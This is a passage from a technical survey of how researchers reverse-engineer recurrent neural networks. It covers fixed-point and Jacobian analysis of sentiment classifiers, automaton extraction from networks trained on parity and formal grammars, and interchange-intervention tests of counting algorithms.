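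A linear approximation is also useful at "slow points", where $q$ is small but not zero, provided the linear term outweighs both the drift at that point and the curvature. A second network, trained to average its last two input pulses, stored the two numbers as a position on a sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds of simulated time to trace the drift along the sheet, whereas the network took about 30 seconds to take in a new pulse and compute the average.

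### Eigenvalues as memory times

Let $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ be the distance from a fixed point $h^*$, found with the input set to zero. Close to $h^*$, the update is approximately

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\mathrm{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t$$

The two matrices are Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. Each entry of the recurrent Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ measures how much a small change in one unit changes another unit one word later. The input Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ measures how much a small change in each part of the input changes each unit.

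An eigenvector of $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ is a pattern of activity that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. After $k$ words without further input, $\lambda^k$ of the pattern remains. If we write this as an exponential decay, $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$, we get the memory time

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|}$$

in words, for any $|\lambda|$ below 1. This is how long the pattern takes to fall to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.98 gives $\tau = -1/\ln 0.98 \approx 50$ words, and 0.68 gives about 2.6. Ten words later, 82% of the first pattern is left and only 2% of the second. At exactly 1 a pattern would last for ever, and above 1 it grows, as it does along the unstable direction of a saddle.

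If an LSTM cell's gates and candidate didn't depend on the previous hidden state, the cell's eigenvalue would be the value of its forget gate. In a real LSTM, the Jacobian also includes indirect effects through other cells and gates. The eigenvalue therefore measures how long a pattern lasts across the whole state, however many cells carry it, but it doesn't identify those cells.

### A running verdict on a line

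In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. Their main example was an LSTM that read Yelp reviews and classified each one after the last word, using a weighted sum of its hidden state.

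They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along it changed the network's output. When the state was off the curve, it returned within a few steps. This structure is called a line attractor, and a network can use it to store a continuous quantity.

The eigenvalues at each fixed point show how long the network retains each pattern. At each point, the slowest-fading pattern had a memory time of about 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the rest faded faster. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the slowest-fading pattern would retain 84% of the first word's effect, and a pattern with a memory time of 100 words would retain 17%.

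We can also follow one word through the linear approximation. If $x_t$ comes $k$ words before the end, its effect on the final state is

$$(J^{\mathrm{rec}})^k J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \left( \ell_a^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t \right)$$

Each word changes the state by $J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t$. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of this change enters pattern $a$, the factor $\lambda_a^k$ gives the fraction that remains after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives its direction. For the slowest pattern, $\ell_1^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words, and $r_1$ pointed along the line. A word like "amazing" therefore moves the state towards one end of the line and "horrible" moves it towards the other, so the state's position along the line represents the network's current estimate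 of the sentiment.

This is a claim about processing, since it describes how the network writes, keeps and reads the stored value. The description is approximate, because the linear version missed the LSTM's next state by about 10%. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linear version through whole reviews, it classified them much worse than the LSTM did. They attributed this to the errors building up, because a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

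A running total also ignores word order. It would add up "not" and "bad" separately, and would do no better than a bag-of-words model, which sums a fixed weight for each word. On Yelp, the gated networks did about two points better than a bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues guessed that some unknown mechanism handled phrases like "not bad".

### How "not" changes the effect of "bad"

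Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that mechanism in a GRU trained on the Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, close to that of the bag-of-words model, so the GRU was using word order.

In the linear approximation around one fixed point, "bad" always gives the same push, because $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is the same whatever came before. To let context in, they expanded the update around a different state. Let $h^{\mathrm{mod}}$ be the state just after a modifier, such as "not" or "extremely". For the next word,

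$$h_t \approx F(h^{\mathrm{mod}}, 0) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},\,0)} \, x_t$$

The first term is where the state would go with no further input, and the second is the effect of the new word. If $w$ holds the readout weights, the word changes the output by $w^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x_t$. The same word can have a different effect after "not" if "not" moves the state to a point where $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is different.

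The first test of the idea used a made-up language with known correct answers. Its words were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points, and a GRU had to keep the running total. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The GRU developed a line attractor, along which ordinary words moved the state. Modifiers pushed the state off the line for exactly as long as they applied, which was one word for "extremely" and four for "not". The approximation reproduced about 92% of a word's full effect on the output.

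With real reviews, nobody had a list of modifiers to start from. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, fed in each of the 10,000 most common words, and measured the size of the change

$$\Delta J^{\mathrm{inp}} = J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}$$

Most words changed the input Jacobian very little. The few that changed it a lot included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with some that are harder to explain, such as "poisoning" and "worst". The cut-off for a large change was arbitrary, but the results reportedly do not depend much on it.

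They then collected the states that followed the modifiers and looked for the directions in which these states varied, excluding the direction of the line. Two components covered 96.2% of the variance, so nearly all the modifiers act within a plane. Negators lie in one part of it and intensifiers in another. The state drifts back from the plane to the line, with a mean decay time of 2.6 words along the first component and 4.3 along the second. The slower decay lets "not" affect a word that comes a few words later. "Zero" and "five" lie only on the faster component, which also strongly changes the effect of "stars". The faster decay still leaves time for this effect because the two words in "zero stars" are adjacent.

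Principal component analysis of the GRU's hidden states had missed this plane. The method ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, which is a poor guide to what the network uses them for. The two largest components, the ones researchers usually plot, do not contain the excursions that modifiers cause. A likely reason is that the excursions are brief and most words don't cause one, so they add little to the total variance. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the plane only because they looked for changes in how the network processes its next input.

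### The bilinear correction

The input Jacobian is a big table, and it could in principle change in a different way after every modifier. It turned out to change in only a few ways. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo wrote it as its value on the line plus $P$ correction terms:

$$J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},\,0)} = J^{\mathrm{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left( (h^{\mathrm{mod}} - h^*)^\top m^p \right) A^p$$

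The bracket is a single number that measures how far the state is from the line in the direction $m^p$. The fixed matrix $A^p$ gives the change in every word's effect per unit of that distance. The correction is bilinear because its product with the next word $x_t$ is linear in the state and linear in the word. One term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

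Some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose that on the line "bad" changes the verdict by −1, that only one correction term matters, and that for "bad" this term is worth +0.8 per unit of distance. If "not" moves the state by 1.5, then "bad" now contributes

$$-1 + 1.5 \times 0.8 = +0.2$$

If three neutral words separate the negation from "bad" and the distance decays with a time constant of 2.6 words, it shrinks to $1.5\,e^{-3/2.6} \approx 0.47$. "Bad" then contributes about −0.62, so the negation has mostly worn off. The same direction can also serve intensifiers, which move the state the opposite way. An intensifier that moves it by −0.5 makes "bad" more negative, at −1.4.

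An LSTM that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on the same reviews worked in much the same way, but the simple recurrent network without gates had no clear modifier plane and barely reacted to "not". In a simple network, the input Jacobian is

$$J^{\mathrm{inp}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(g'(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)\big)\, W$$

so the previous state can only change the slope $g'$ of each unit's squashing function. With the usual tanh this slope is never negative, and to reverse the effect of "bad" the network would have to turn down the units that make the word negative and leave on others that make it positive. This is possible, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that simple networks fail because they are hard to train. Gates multiply one quantity by another, which makes such a correction much easier to build.

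### Taking the mechanism out and rebuilding it

If the GRU handles context by leaving the line in these directions, preventing this should remove only the effect of context. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this by running the GRU and removing, after every word, the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace, this time with three dimensions. Amnesic probing uses the same operation.

One experiment tested a GRU with and without a particular three-dimensional subspace on three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it.", a version with "extremely" and "definitely" added, and a version with "not" and "don't". The intact GRU gave a different prediction for each review. With the subspace removed, the GRU still added up the ordinary words, but the paths for the three reviews overlapped. On the whole test set, removing the subspace reduced accuracy as much as shuffling the words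 did, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

This control is stronger than the one in the first amnesic probing study, where random removals often did great damage too. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the failure, because only three directions were removed. The failure also fits the account, since the GRU lost the effect of modifiers but kept the running total.

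Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also applied the account to a much simpler model, a bag-of-words model to which they added 400 modifier words. Each word after a modifier gets an extra weight, which fades exponentially with distance from the modifier. The fullest version also treats the beginning and end of a review as modifiers. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews.

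| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifier words | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifier words, beginnings and ends | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the simple model recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage over bag-of-words and beat the LSTM. The results on IMDB were less clear. The GRU was hardly better than bag-of-words, so there was little advantage to recover, and the simple model recovered only 60% of the LSTM's advantage.

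The match on Yelp shows that fading modifiers are enough to get most of the benefit of word order in this task. It doesn't show that the GRU benefits from word order in the same way, because the simple model learned its weights from the reviews, not from the GRU, and has about six weights for every word in the vocabulary. The evidence about the GRU itself comes from the removal test.

The GRU's behavior was also the reason for including beginnings and ends. Its learned starting state lies far from the line attractor, in a region where $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is similar to what it is after "extremely", so the first words of a review have a larger effect. Moving the starting state out of the modifier plane lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews, while moving it out of a random plane did not lower it.

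Another reason the last words of a review count for more is that a word's effect on the prediction starts large and takes about 50 words to shrink to its lasting value. The review ends before the effects of its last words have fully shrunk. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review removed this emphasis, but the network then classified 20 fewer reviews correctly.

### A network driven by noise

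The sentiment networks settle near a line whenever the input stops. Fixed points explain little about the simple recurrent networks that Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained to imitate hidden Markov models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states, switches between them at random, and produces outputs with probabilities that depend on its current state. In the paper's smallest example, the first state nearly always produces output 1, the second nearly always produces output 3, and the model switches states with a probability of 5% at each step.

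The networks received only random noise as input and were trained to produce sequences with the right statistics, so they had to turn the noise into occasional switches. Torre and colleagues found only one fixed point in total, although one would expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state, like the eight memories in Sussillo and Barak's example. With the noise turned off, the state went to that single point and stayed there.

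With the noise on, the state circled the fixed point along a closed orbit that widened as the noise got stronger. To see where the switches came from, Torre and colleagues restarted the network many times from each region of the orbit and measured how long the most likely output took to change.

- **Clusters.** The state lingers here for more than eight steps on average. Each cluster corresponds to one set of output probabilities.
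- **Kick-zones.** Here a change takes between two and eight steps, and small displacements in some directions grow.
- **Transitions.** The output changes within two steps, as the state moves quickly to the other cluster.

Torre and colleagues started several runs from the same state and gave each run different noise. The runs spread out when that state was in a cluster but stayed together when it was in a transition. Noise therefore determines when a transition begins but has little influence once it is under way.

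The switches can be traced to six of the 150 units. These "kick-neurons" form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. A unit in this network outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. The kick-neurons' inputs are far below the threshold in a cluster but close to it in a kick-zone, where a little noise can turn the units on. The units within a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and pass it on to the kick-neurons.

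Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by changing it while the network ran. Silencing the kick-neurons, or cutting off the noise that reached them through the larger populations, kept the state in its cluster. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. The same changes to units outside the circuit did not disrupt the switching.

For networks trained on more complicated Markov models, with three states or a cycle of four, Torre and colleagues found several copies of the same orbit, each joining a pair of clusters. The study connects a description of the whole state with particular units and weights, which the sentiment studies did not attempt. It started from the whole state and worked towards its parts, whereas Lakretz and colleagues had started from single units in the LSTM. But the networks were smaller than language models, and the processes they were trained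 on were simple and fully known, unlike natural language.

Torre and colleagues write that linearising around the fixed point gave "limited insight", because the fixed point doesn't explain the orbit. But the Jacobians they computed at many places along the orbit were useful, even though there were almost no fixed points.

### From classifiers to language models

Line attractors appear in tasks with two possible answers. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to tasks with more than two. A network that sorts news articles into three subjects keeps its state near a triangle of slow points, and words like "football" push the state towards the corner for sport. With $N$ separate classes, the slow points fill a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, because only the relative scores matter. When the classes have an order, as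 star ratings do, a plane is enough.

The pattern doesn't always hold, even among small classifiers. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained networks with 10 to 20 hidden units to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but the networks often used fewer. In the four networks whose fixed points they list, they found three to five stable points with saddles between them, and no continuous shape.

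The network has only three stable points for seven types of request, yet its final states formed seven clear clusters. Evidently the network doesn't have to settle at a stable point, since its state only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends. A larger follow-up, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), found that the clusters for rare types degrade when some types are much more common than others.

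Language modelling is much more demanding than classification. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied chooses among 50,000 words. The rule for separate classes would require 49,999 dimensions, but each layer has only 650 units. The LSTM also has to make a prediction after every word, and what it needs to remember keeps changing. Aitken and colleagues do not expect adding up evidence to be enough for language modelling or translation, though it may be a useful part of the solution. Sussillo and Barak had warned that their own tasks were intentionally simple.

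Another difficulty is that fixed points describe where the state would go if the input stayed the same, but in a sentence the input changes at every step. The sentiment studies held the input at zero, which is close to the average word vector in that LSTM. When the input changes, the fixed points may move. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracks a moving fixed point in an image classifier called a Continuous Thought Machine, which updates its state repeatedly while it processes a picture. The fixed point shifts at every update, and the state follows about one step behind. This motion is still easy to describe because the state is drawn so strongly to the fixed point, with a typical largest eigenvalue of only 0.15. A network that must remember something for twenty words can't have such a strong pull, because it would forget too quickly.

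One remedy is to switch between many linear approximations. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) developed this idea in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. It suits the LSTM's number units, whose memory depends on context. In the made-up example from the previous section, the forget gate of unit 988 was about 0.98 between the subject and its verb and about 0.02 afterwards. Taken as eigenvalues, these give memory times of 50 words and a quarter of a word, which no single linearisation could describe.

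Measurements on the LSTM itself illustrate the problem. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) estimated memory times for single units without looking for fixed points. They gave the LSTM the second part of long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, once after the real first part and once after unrelated text, and measured how many words it took for the difference in a unit's activity to halve. About 70% of the second-layer units they measured took fewer than three words, and about 13% took more than seven. Unit 1150 took about seven words, but the number units 776 and 988 took only about three.

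The three-word figure is an average over places where two parts of a sentence were joined by a comma and "and". By that point the first subject has usually had its verb, so the number units no longer need to hold its number. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how long they can hold a number when the verb is still to come, which can be across a long phrase.

For language models, the most promising part of the method may be its analysis of how context changes the input Jacobian, which depends less heavily on fixed points. Unit 1150 changes the input Jacobian for "cars" by affecting the gates of the number units, as "not" changes it for "bad". A researcher could look for words after which nouns affect the number units differently, and might find the signals that turn unit 1150 on and off.

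Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left other tasks to future work. Their search compares each state with a point on the line attractor, where no modifier is active, but a language model may have no such neutral state in the middle of a sentence. Larger networks will at least be available for testing the search, since *ParaRNN* (2025) showed how to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, with results competitive with modern architectures.

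## The state update as an algorithm

A linear approximation describes the state update near one point. For some tasks, a small program that goes through the same steps as the network can describe the update for every input. To test such a program, we have to check that the state encodes the program's variables and that each new symbol changes the state in the way the program changes those variables.

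### Running parity with two states

In the running parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s. After each symbol, it has to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It only needs to remember whether the number is odd, not the number itself.

A finite automaton can do this. It has a fixed set of states with an output for each, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Parity needs two states and four transitions:

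| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the string 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, which gives the correct output, 1.

Automaton extraction is a way to look for such a machine inside a trained network. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, with these made-up values after every string of up to two symbols:

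| String | none | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The values fall into a low group and a high group, and each symbol either keeps the value in its group or moves it to the other. Before any input, the value is low. A 0 leaves it low (0.08) and a 1 makes it high (0.93). Once the value is high, a 0 leaves it high (0.91) and a 1 makes it low again (0.04). These are the four transitions of the parity automaton. The state after "0" is also low, and the next symbol has the same effect on it as on the initial state, which provides a second check on the transitions from the low group.

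The last step merges any groups that give the same outputs after every possible continuation, which leaves the smallest automaton with the same behaviour.

A grouping only works if all the states in a group behave alike. If $p(h)$ is the group of the hidden state $h$, then for any two states $h$ and $h'$ and every symbol $x$,

$$p(h) = p(h') \;\Rightarrow\; p(F(h, x)) = p(F(h', x))$$

If this condition fails, the network's state holds information that the groups leave out. For example, the hand-built cell C keeps the grammatical number of the first noun for four words. If we group its states by content, the word "cars" sometimes leaves +1 unchanged and sometimes replaces it with −1. To fix this, we would have to split the +1 group by how many more words the cell will keep its value, and we would discover the timer. We would only see the problem if some of the test sentences were long enough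 for the timer to run out.

### Choosing the groups

Grouping hidden states is much harder when a network has hundreds of units. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) trace the idea of grouping them to Giles and colleagues, who clustered the hidden states of recurrent networks in the early 1990s and recovered the automata behind small artificial languages. A common benchmark is the seven Tomita grammars, rules for strings of 0s and 1s such as "no three 0s in a row".

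In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals instead. Even with two intervals per unit, a network of 50 units has $2^{50}$ possible groups. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on their own networks. The extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. Clustering avoids creating so many states, but it requires choosing the number of clusters in advance.

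The method that Weiss and colleagues proposed starts with a single group and splits it only when necessary. It relies on L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher has to supply a string that proves it. The trained network can answer the first kind of question by classifying the string. Nobody can check every string to answer the second, so the method compares the proposed automaton with the groups found so far:

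1. Find two strings that lead to the same group but to different states of the automaton.
2. Find an ending after which the automaton accepts one of these strings and rejects the other. There always is one, because L\* never proposes an automaton with interchangeable states.
3. Add the ending to both strings and run them through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, that string is the counterexample L\* needs. If it agrees on both, the two hidden states differ in a way that matters, so split the group.

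Every split therefore rests on strings that the network really does treat differently.

For GRUs trained on the seven Tomita grammars, the method recovered each correct automaton in under two seconds. It also found errors in networks that had made none on their training or test strings. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to recognise balanced parentheses, nested up to 11 deep, until it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each automaton that L\* proposed was right up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, as far as eight. The method then found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the GRU accepted. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses made no errors on 2,000 test strings, but the method found that it accepted invalid addresses such as "25.net" and "5x.nem".

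The extraction did not converge on the email network. After three minutes it had produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the LSTM had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

An extraction that does settle can also be wrong. The search stops when the automaton and the groups agree, but both may be wrong about the same strings, and in one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly. We can compare two finite automata conclusively, because if they have $m$ and $n$ states and agree on all strings of up to $m + n - 2$ symbols, they agree on all strings. We have no such limit for a network, because we don't know how many states it has in this sense. Some tasks, such as recognising balanced parentheses at every depth, are also impossible for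 any finite automaton, so one that is right up to depth eight can at best describe the GRU within that range.

### How a parity automaton develops during training

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) traces where the parity automaton comes from by extracting an automaton after every pass through the training data. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 units and learned from all strings of up to 10 symbols. The paper counts two hidden states as the same if they are closer than a small threshold.

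At first the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because small initial weights kept the hidden states close together. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, as if the network were memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. The error then also fell to zero on much longer strings, up to 10,000 symbols.

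Training doesn't reward correct answers on long strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Suppose two strings require the same output after every continuation, and the network already handles the first one correctly. Nearby hidden states lead to similar outputs, so moving the second state towards the first is a quick way to reduce the error on the second string. From a simplified model of two such states, van Rossem and Saxe derived that they merge only if the required outputs always agree and

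$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

$N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, and $G$, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained update shrinks the distance between states. $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ depends on the architecture. With $G = 0.5$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side is $4N$ for strings of two symbols and $64N$ for strings of six, so long strings merge more readily than short ones. More data and smaller initial weights also make strings merge more readily.

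The experiments matched these predictions. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols rose from chance to perfect at a sharp boundary. Networks on both sides of the boundary had fitted their training data, so training accuracy did not distinguish those that had learned parity from those that had stored a tree.

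The final automaton still had far more than two states, because many equivalent states never merged. Merging them afterwards with a standard algorithm gave exactly the two-state automaton. The network therefore computes parity with the two-state algorithm, but its hidden states include several separate versions of Even and Odd.

This is stronger evidence for a finite machine than a good match on a sample of strings. If two hidden states are identical, the network will process any further input identically from either one. So once every transition leads to a state already on the list, the list covers strings of any length. The weakness is that the threshold treats close states as identical, and close states could drift apart over many steps unless the update keeps shrinking the difference between them. The network's success on strings of 10,000 symbols suggests that they don't drift apart.

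Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks defined by randomly generated automata, but the hidden states of a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear pattern of merging.

### Numbers and words as input

Parity has two symbols, so a table can list what each one does. Many networks take real numbers as input, so their tables would need infinitely many columns. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label each transition with an interval instead of a symbol. They record a network's hidden states and outputs on many sequences, arrange the sequences in a tree, and merge tree states that have similar hidden vectors and the same output.

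They tested this on a version of the Tomita grammars with numbers between −10 and 10. The rule against three 0s in a row, for example, became a rule against three negative numbers in a row. All seven automata matched their networks on every test sequence, and none had more than four states. But the method requires the user to divide the inputs into classes beforehand. That was easy here because the rules depend only on whether each number is negative, but it would be much harder for a network trained on real data.

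The extracted automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. It may also accept some that the network rejects, because each interval covers the full range of numbers seen for that transition. With too few recordings, it can also reject sequences that the network accepts.

Ginn and colleagues applied extraction to real words. Their machines produce output at each transition, so the machines can turn the basic form of a word into an inflected form letter by letter. For Cebuano, the extracted machine got 86.5% of test words right, the same as a machine written by linguistics students, though it had 280 states and the students' machine had 30. Accuracy was much lower, at 20%, for turning French spelling into pronunciation. One difficulty is that the networks read from left to right, but a letter's sound can depend on what follows it, like the "c" in "cat" and "cent".

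These machines are only weak evidence about how ordinary networks process words. Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate machines, so they used simple recurrent networks, which are easier to convert than gated ones. They also added a training penalty that encourages the update to behave like a finite machine, and they scored the machines against the correct words rather than the network's own outputs.

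### Interchange interventions

An automaton treats the whole hidden state as a single item, so when the hidden state holds several things at once, the automaton needs a separate state for every combination and becomes unwieldy. Causal abstraction instead compares the network with an algorithm that has several variables, and matches each variable to a part of the hidden state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of these parts affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

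The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, stops both runs, and copies part of the source state into the base state. The base run then continues from the altered state. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

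Copying a recurrent network's entire state from the source run into the base run would not help identify the algorithm, because the base run would then continue like the source run whatever algorithm the network used. The test must copy only the relevant part of the state, which may not be a set of units.

Suppose two units hold $c + p$ and $c - p$, where $c$ is a count and $p$ is a phase, either −1 or +1. The base state has a count of 3 and a phase of −1, so the units hold (2, 4). The source state has a count of 1 and a phase of +1, so the units hold (2, 0). Copying the first unit from the source to the base changes nothing, and copying the second transfers the phase along with the count, so we can't transfer the count alone by copying either unit.

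Distributed alignment search solves this problem by learning new axes for the state. It multiplies the state by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns or reflects the axes but keeps them perpendicular, swaps some of the new coordinates, and turns the result back:

$$h^{\mathrm{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h^{\mathrm{base}} + D\,Q h^{\mathrm{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. In the example, rotating the axes gives one coordinate proportional to $c$ and another proportional to $p$. Swapping the first produces the state (0, 2), which has a count of 1 and the same phase of −1.

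The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent so that as many swaps as possible produce the algorithm's answers. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new swaps.

### Counting up and counting down

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this method to find out how recurrent networks count. A network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols (D) and then a trigger (T). It must then output one R for each D, followed by an end symbol. For example, the correct output after "D D D T" is "R R R end".

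Two simple programs can do this. The up-down program keeps one count, which rises with every D and falls with every R, and a phase that records whether the trigger has appeared. It stops when the count returns to zero. The up-up program also tracks the phase, but it keeps separate counts of the Ds and Rs and stops when they are equal.

Both programs always give the right answer, so the network's ordinary output cannot distinguish them, but swaps can. With the base input "D D D T R" and the source input "D D D D T R R R", the up-down program's count is 2 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The up-up program's counts are 3 and 1 in the base run and 4 and 3 in the source run.

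| Variable copied from the source | Values after the swap | Rest of the base run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | R R end |
| Up-down: count | 1 | R end |
| Up-up: count of Ds | 4 Ds, 1 R | R R R end |
| Up-up: count of Rs | 3 Ds, 3 Rs | end |

The up-down program passes the test for this pair of inputs if copying some part of the hidden state makes the network output one more R and then stop. Grant and colleagues trained each alignment on 10,000 swaps and counted a swap as a success only if the network produced every remaining R and the end symbol correctly.

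They trained five 128-unit GRUs on each version of the task. In the first version, there were three kinds of D symbol, all different from R. In the second, the same symbol served for both D and R, so the network had to use the trigger to tell them apart. The table shows average interchange accuracy in per cent for the orthogonal maps described above and for linear maps, which need not keep the axes perpendicular.

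| Variable | Different symbols, orthogonal | Different symbols, linear | Same symbol, orthogonal | Same symbol, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down: count | 94.6 | 99.1 | 37.0 | 99.1 |
| Up-down: phase | 93.7 | 98.8 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Up-up: count of Ds | 48.1 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 97.4 |
| Up-up: count of Rs | 41.7 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 98.1 |

With different symbols and an orthogonal map, the up-down program is clearly the better match. A plot of one such GRU's states also supports this program. The state moves along a line while the network processes Ds, jumps sideways at the trigger, and then moves in the opposite direction. The match is not exact, because swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. The stored count is therefore more like a position on a scale than a whole number in a computer's memory.

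Swapping single units would not have revealed this count. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the count, but copying both gave the up-down answer in only 39.9% of cases.

When one symbol serves for both D and R, neither program fits the GRUs well under an orthogonal map, but both fit almost perfectly under a linear one. A plot of one of these GRUs shows a third pattern, in which the state keeps moving in the same direction during the response, at a speed that depends on the quantity. Grant and colleagues wrote a program that works in a similar way, crossing a fixed distance in four steps after four Ds or in ten steps after ten. Its accuracy was 58.1% with an orthogonal map and 89.4% with a linear one. Although this program resembled the plot most closely, it scored lower under the linear map than the other two.

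A made-up network shows how a linear map can fit the wrong program. Its state has two units, which hold the count of Ds and the count of Rs. In the example above, the base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (4, 3). A linear map can use the difference between the counts as the first coordinate and the count of Rs as the second, which makes the base state (2, 1) and the source state (1, 3). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is (2, 1) in the original units. The network then outputs one more R and stops, as the up-down program predicts, even though the network has two counters.

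An orthogonal map has to pair the difference with a perpendicular coordinate, the sum. The same swap then gives (2.5, 1.5), a state that the network never reaches by counting whole symbols, and the network may not stop at the right time.

A swap reads a value from the source state along some directions and writes it into the base state along others. The two sets of directions are the same for an orthogonal map but can differ for a linear one, so a linear map may read a quantity that the network merely encodes and write it where the network will use it. Something like this may explain the high up-up scores. A state that held only the up-down count and phase would be the same after four Ds and three Rs as after two Ds and one R. Copying the count of Ds from these two states should have different effects, so a network with no other information couldn't pass both tests. The GRUs' states evidently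 contain more information than the up-down program uses, but the scores don't show whether the GRUs use this extra information without intervention.

In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) extended swaps to pairs of networks by copying part of one network's state into another, and found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

Transformers solve the counting task by recounting the earlier symbols at every step instead of keeping a running count, so replacing one state has little effect. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer state at the latest symbol in a two-layer transformer, the model still gave its original answer in 96.4% of cases.

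### Maps that can fit any algorithm

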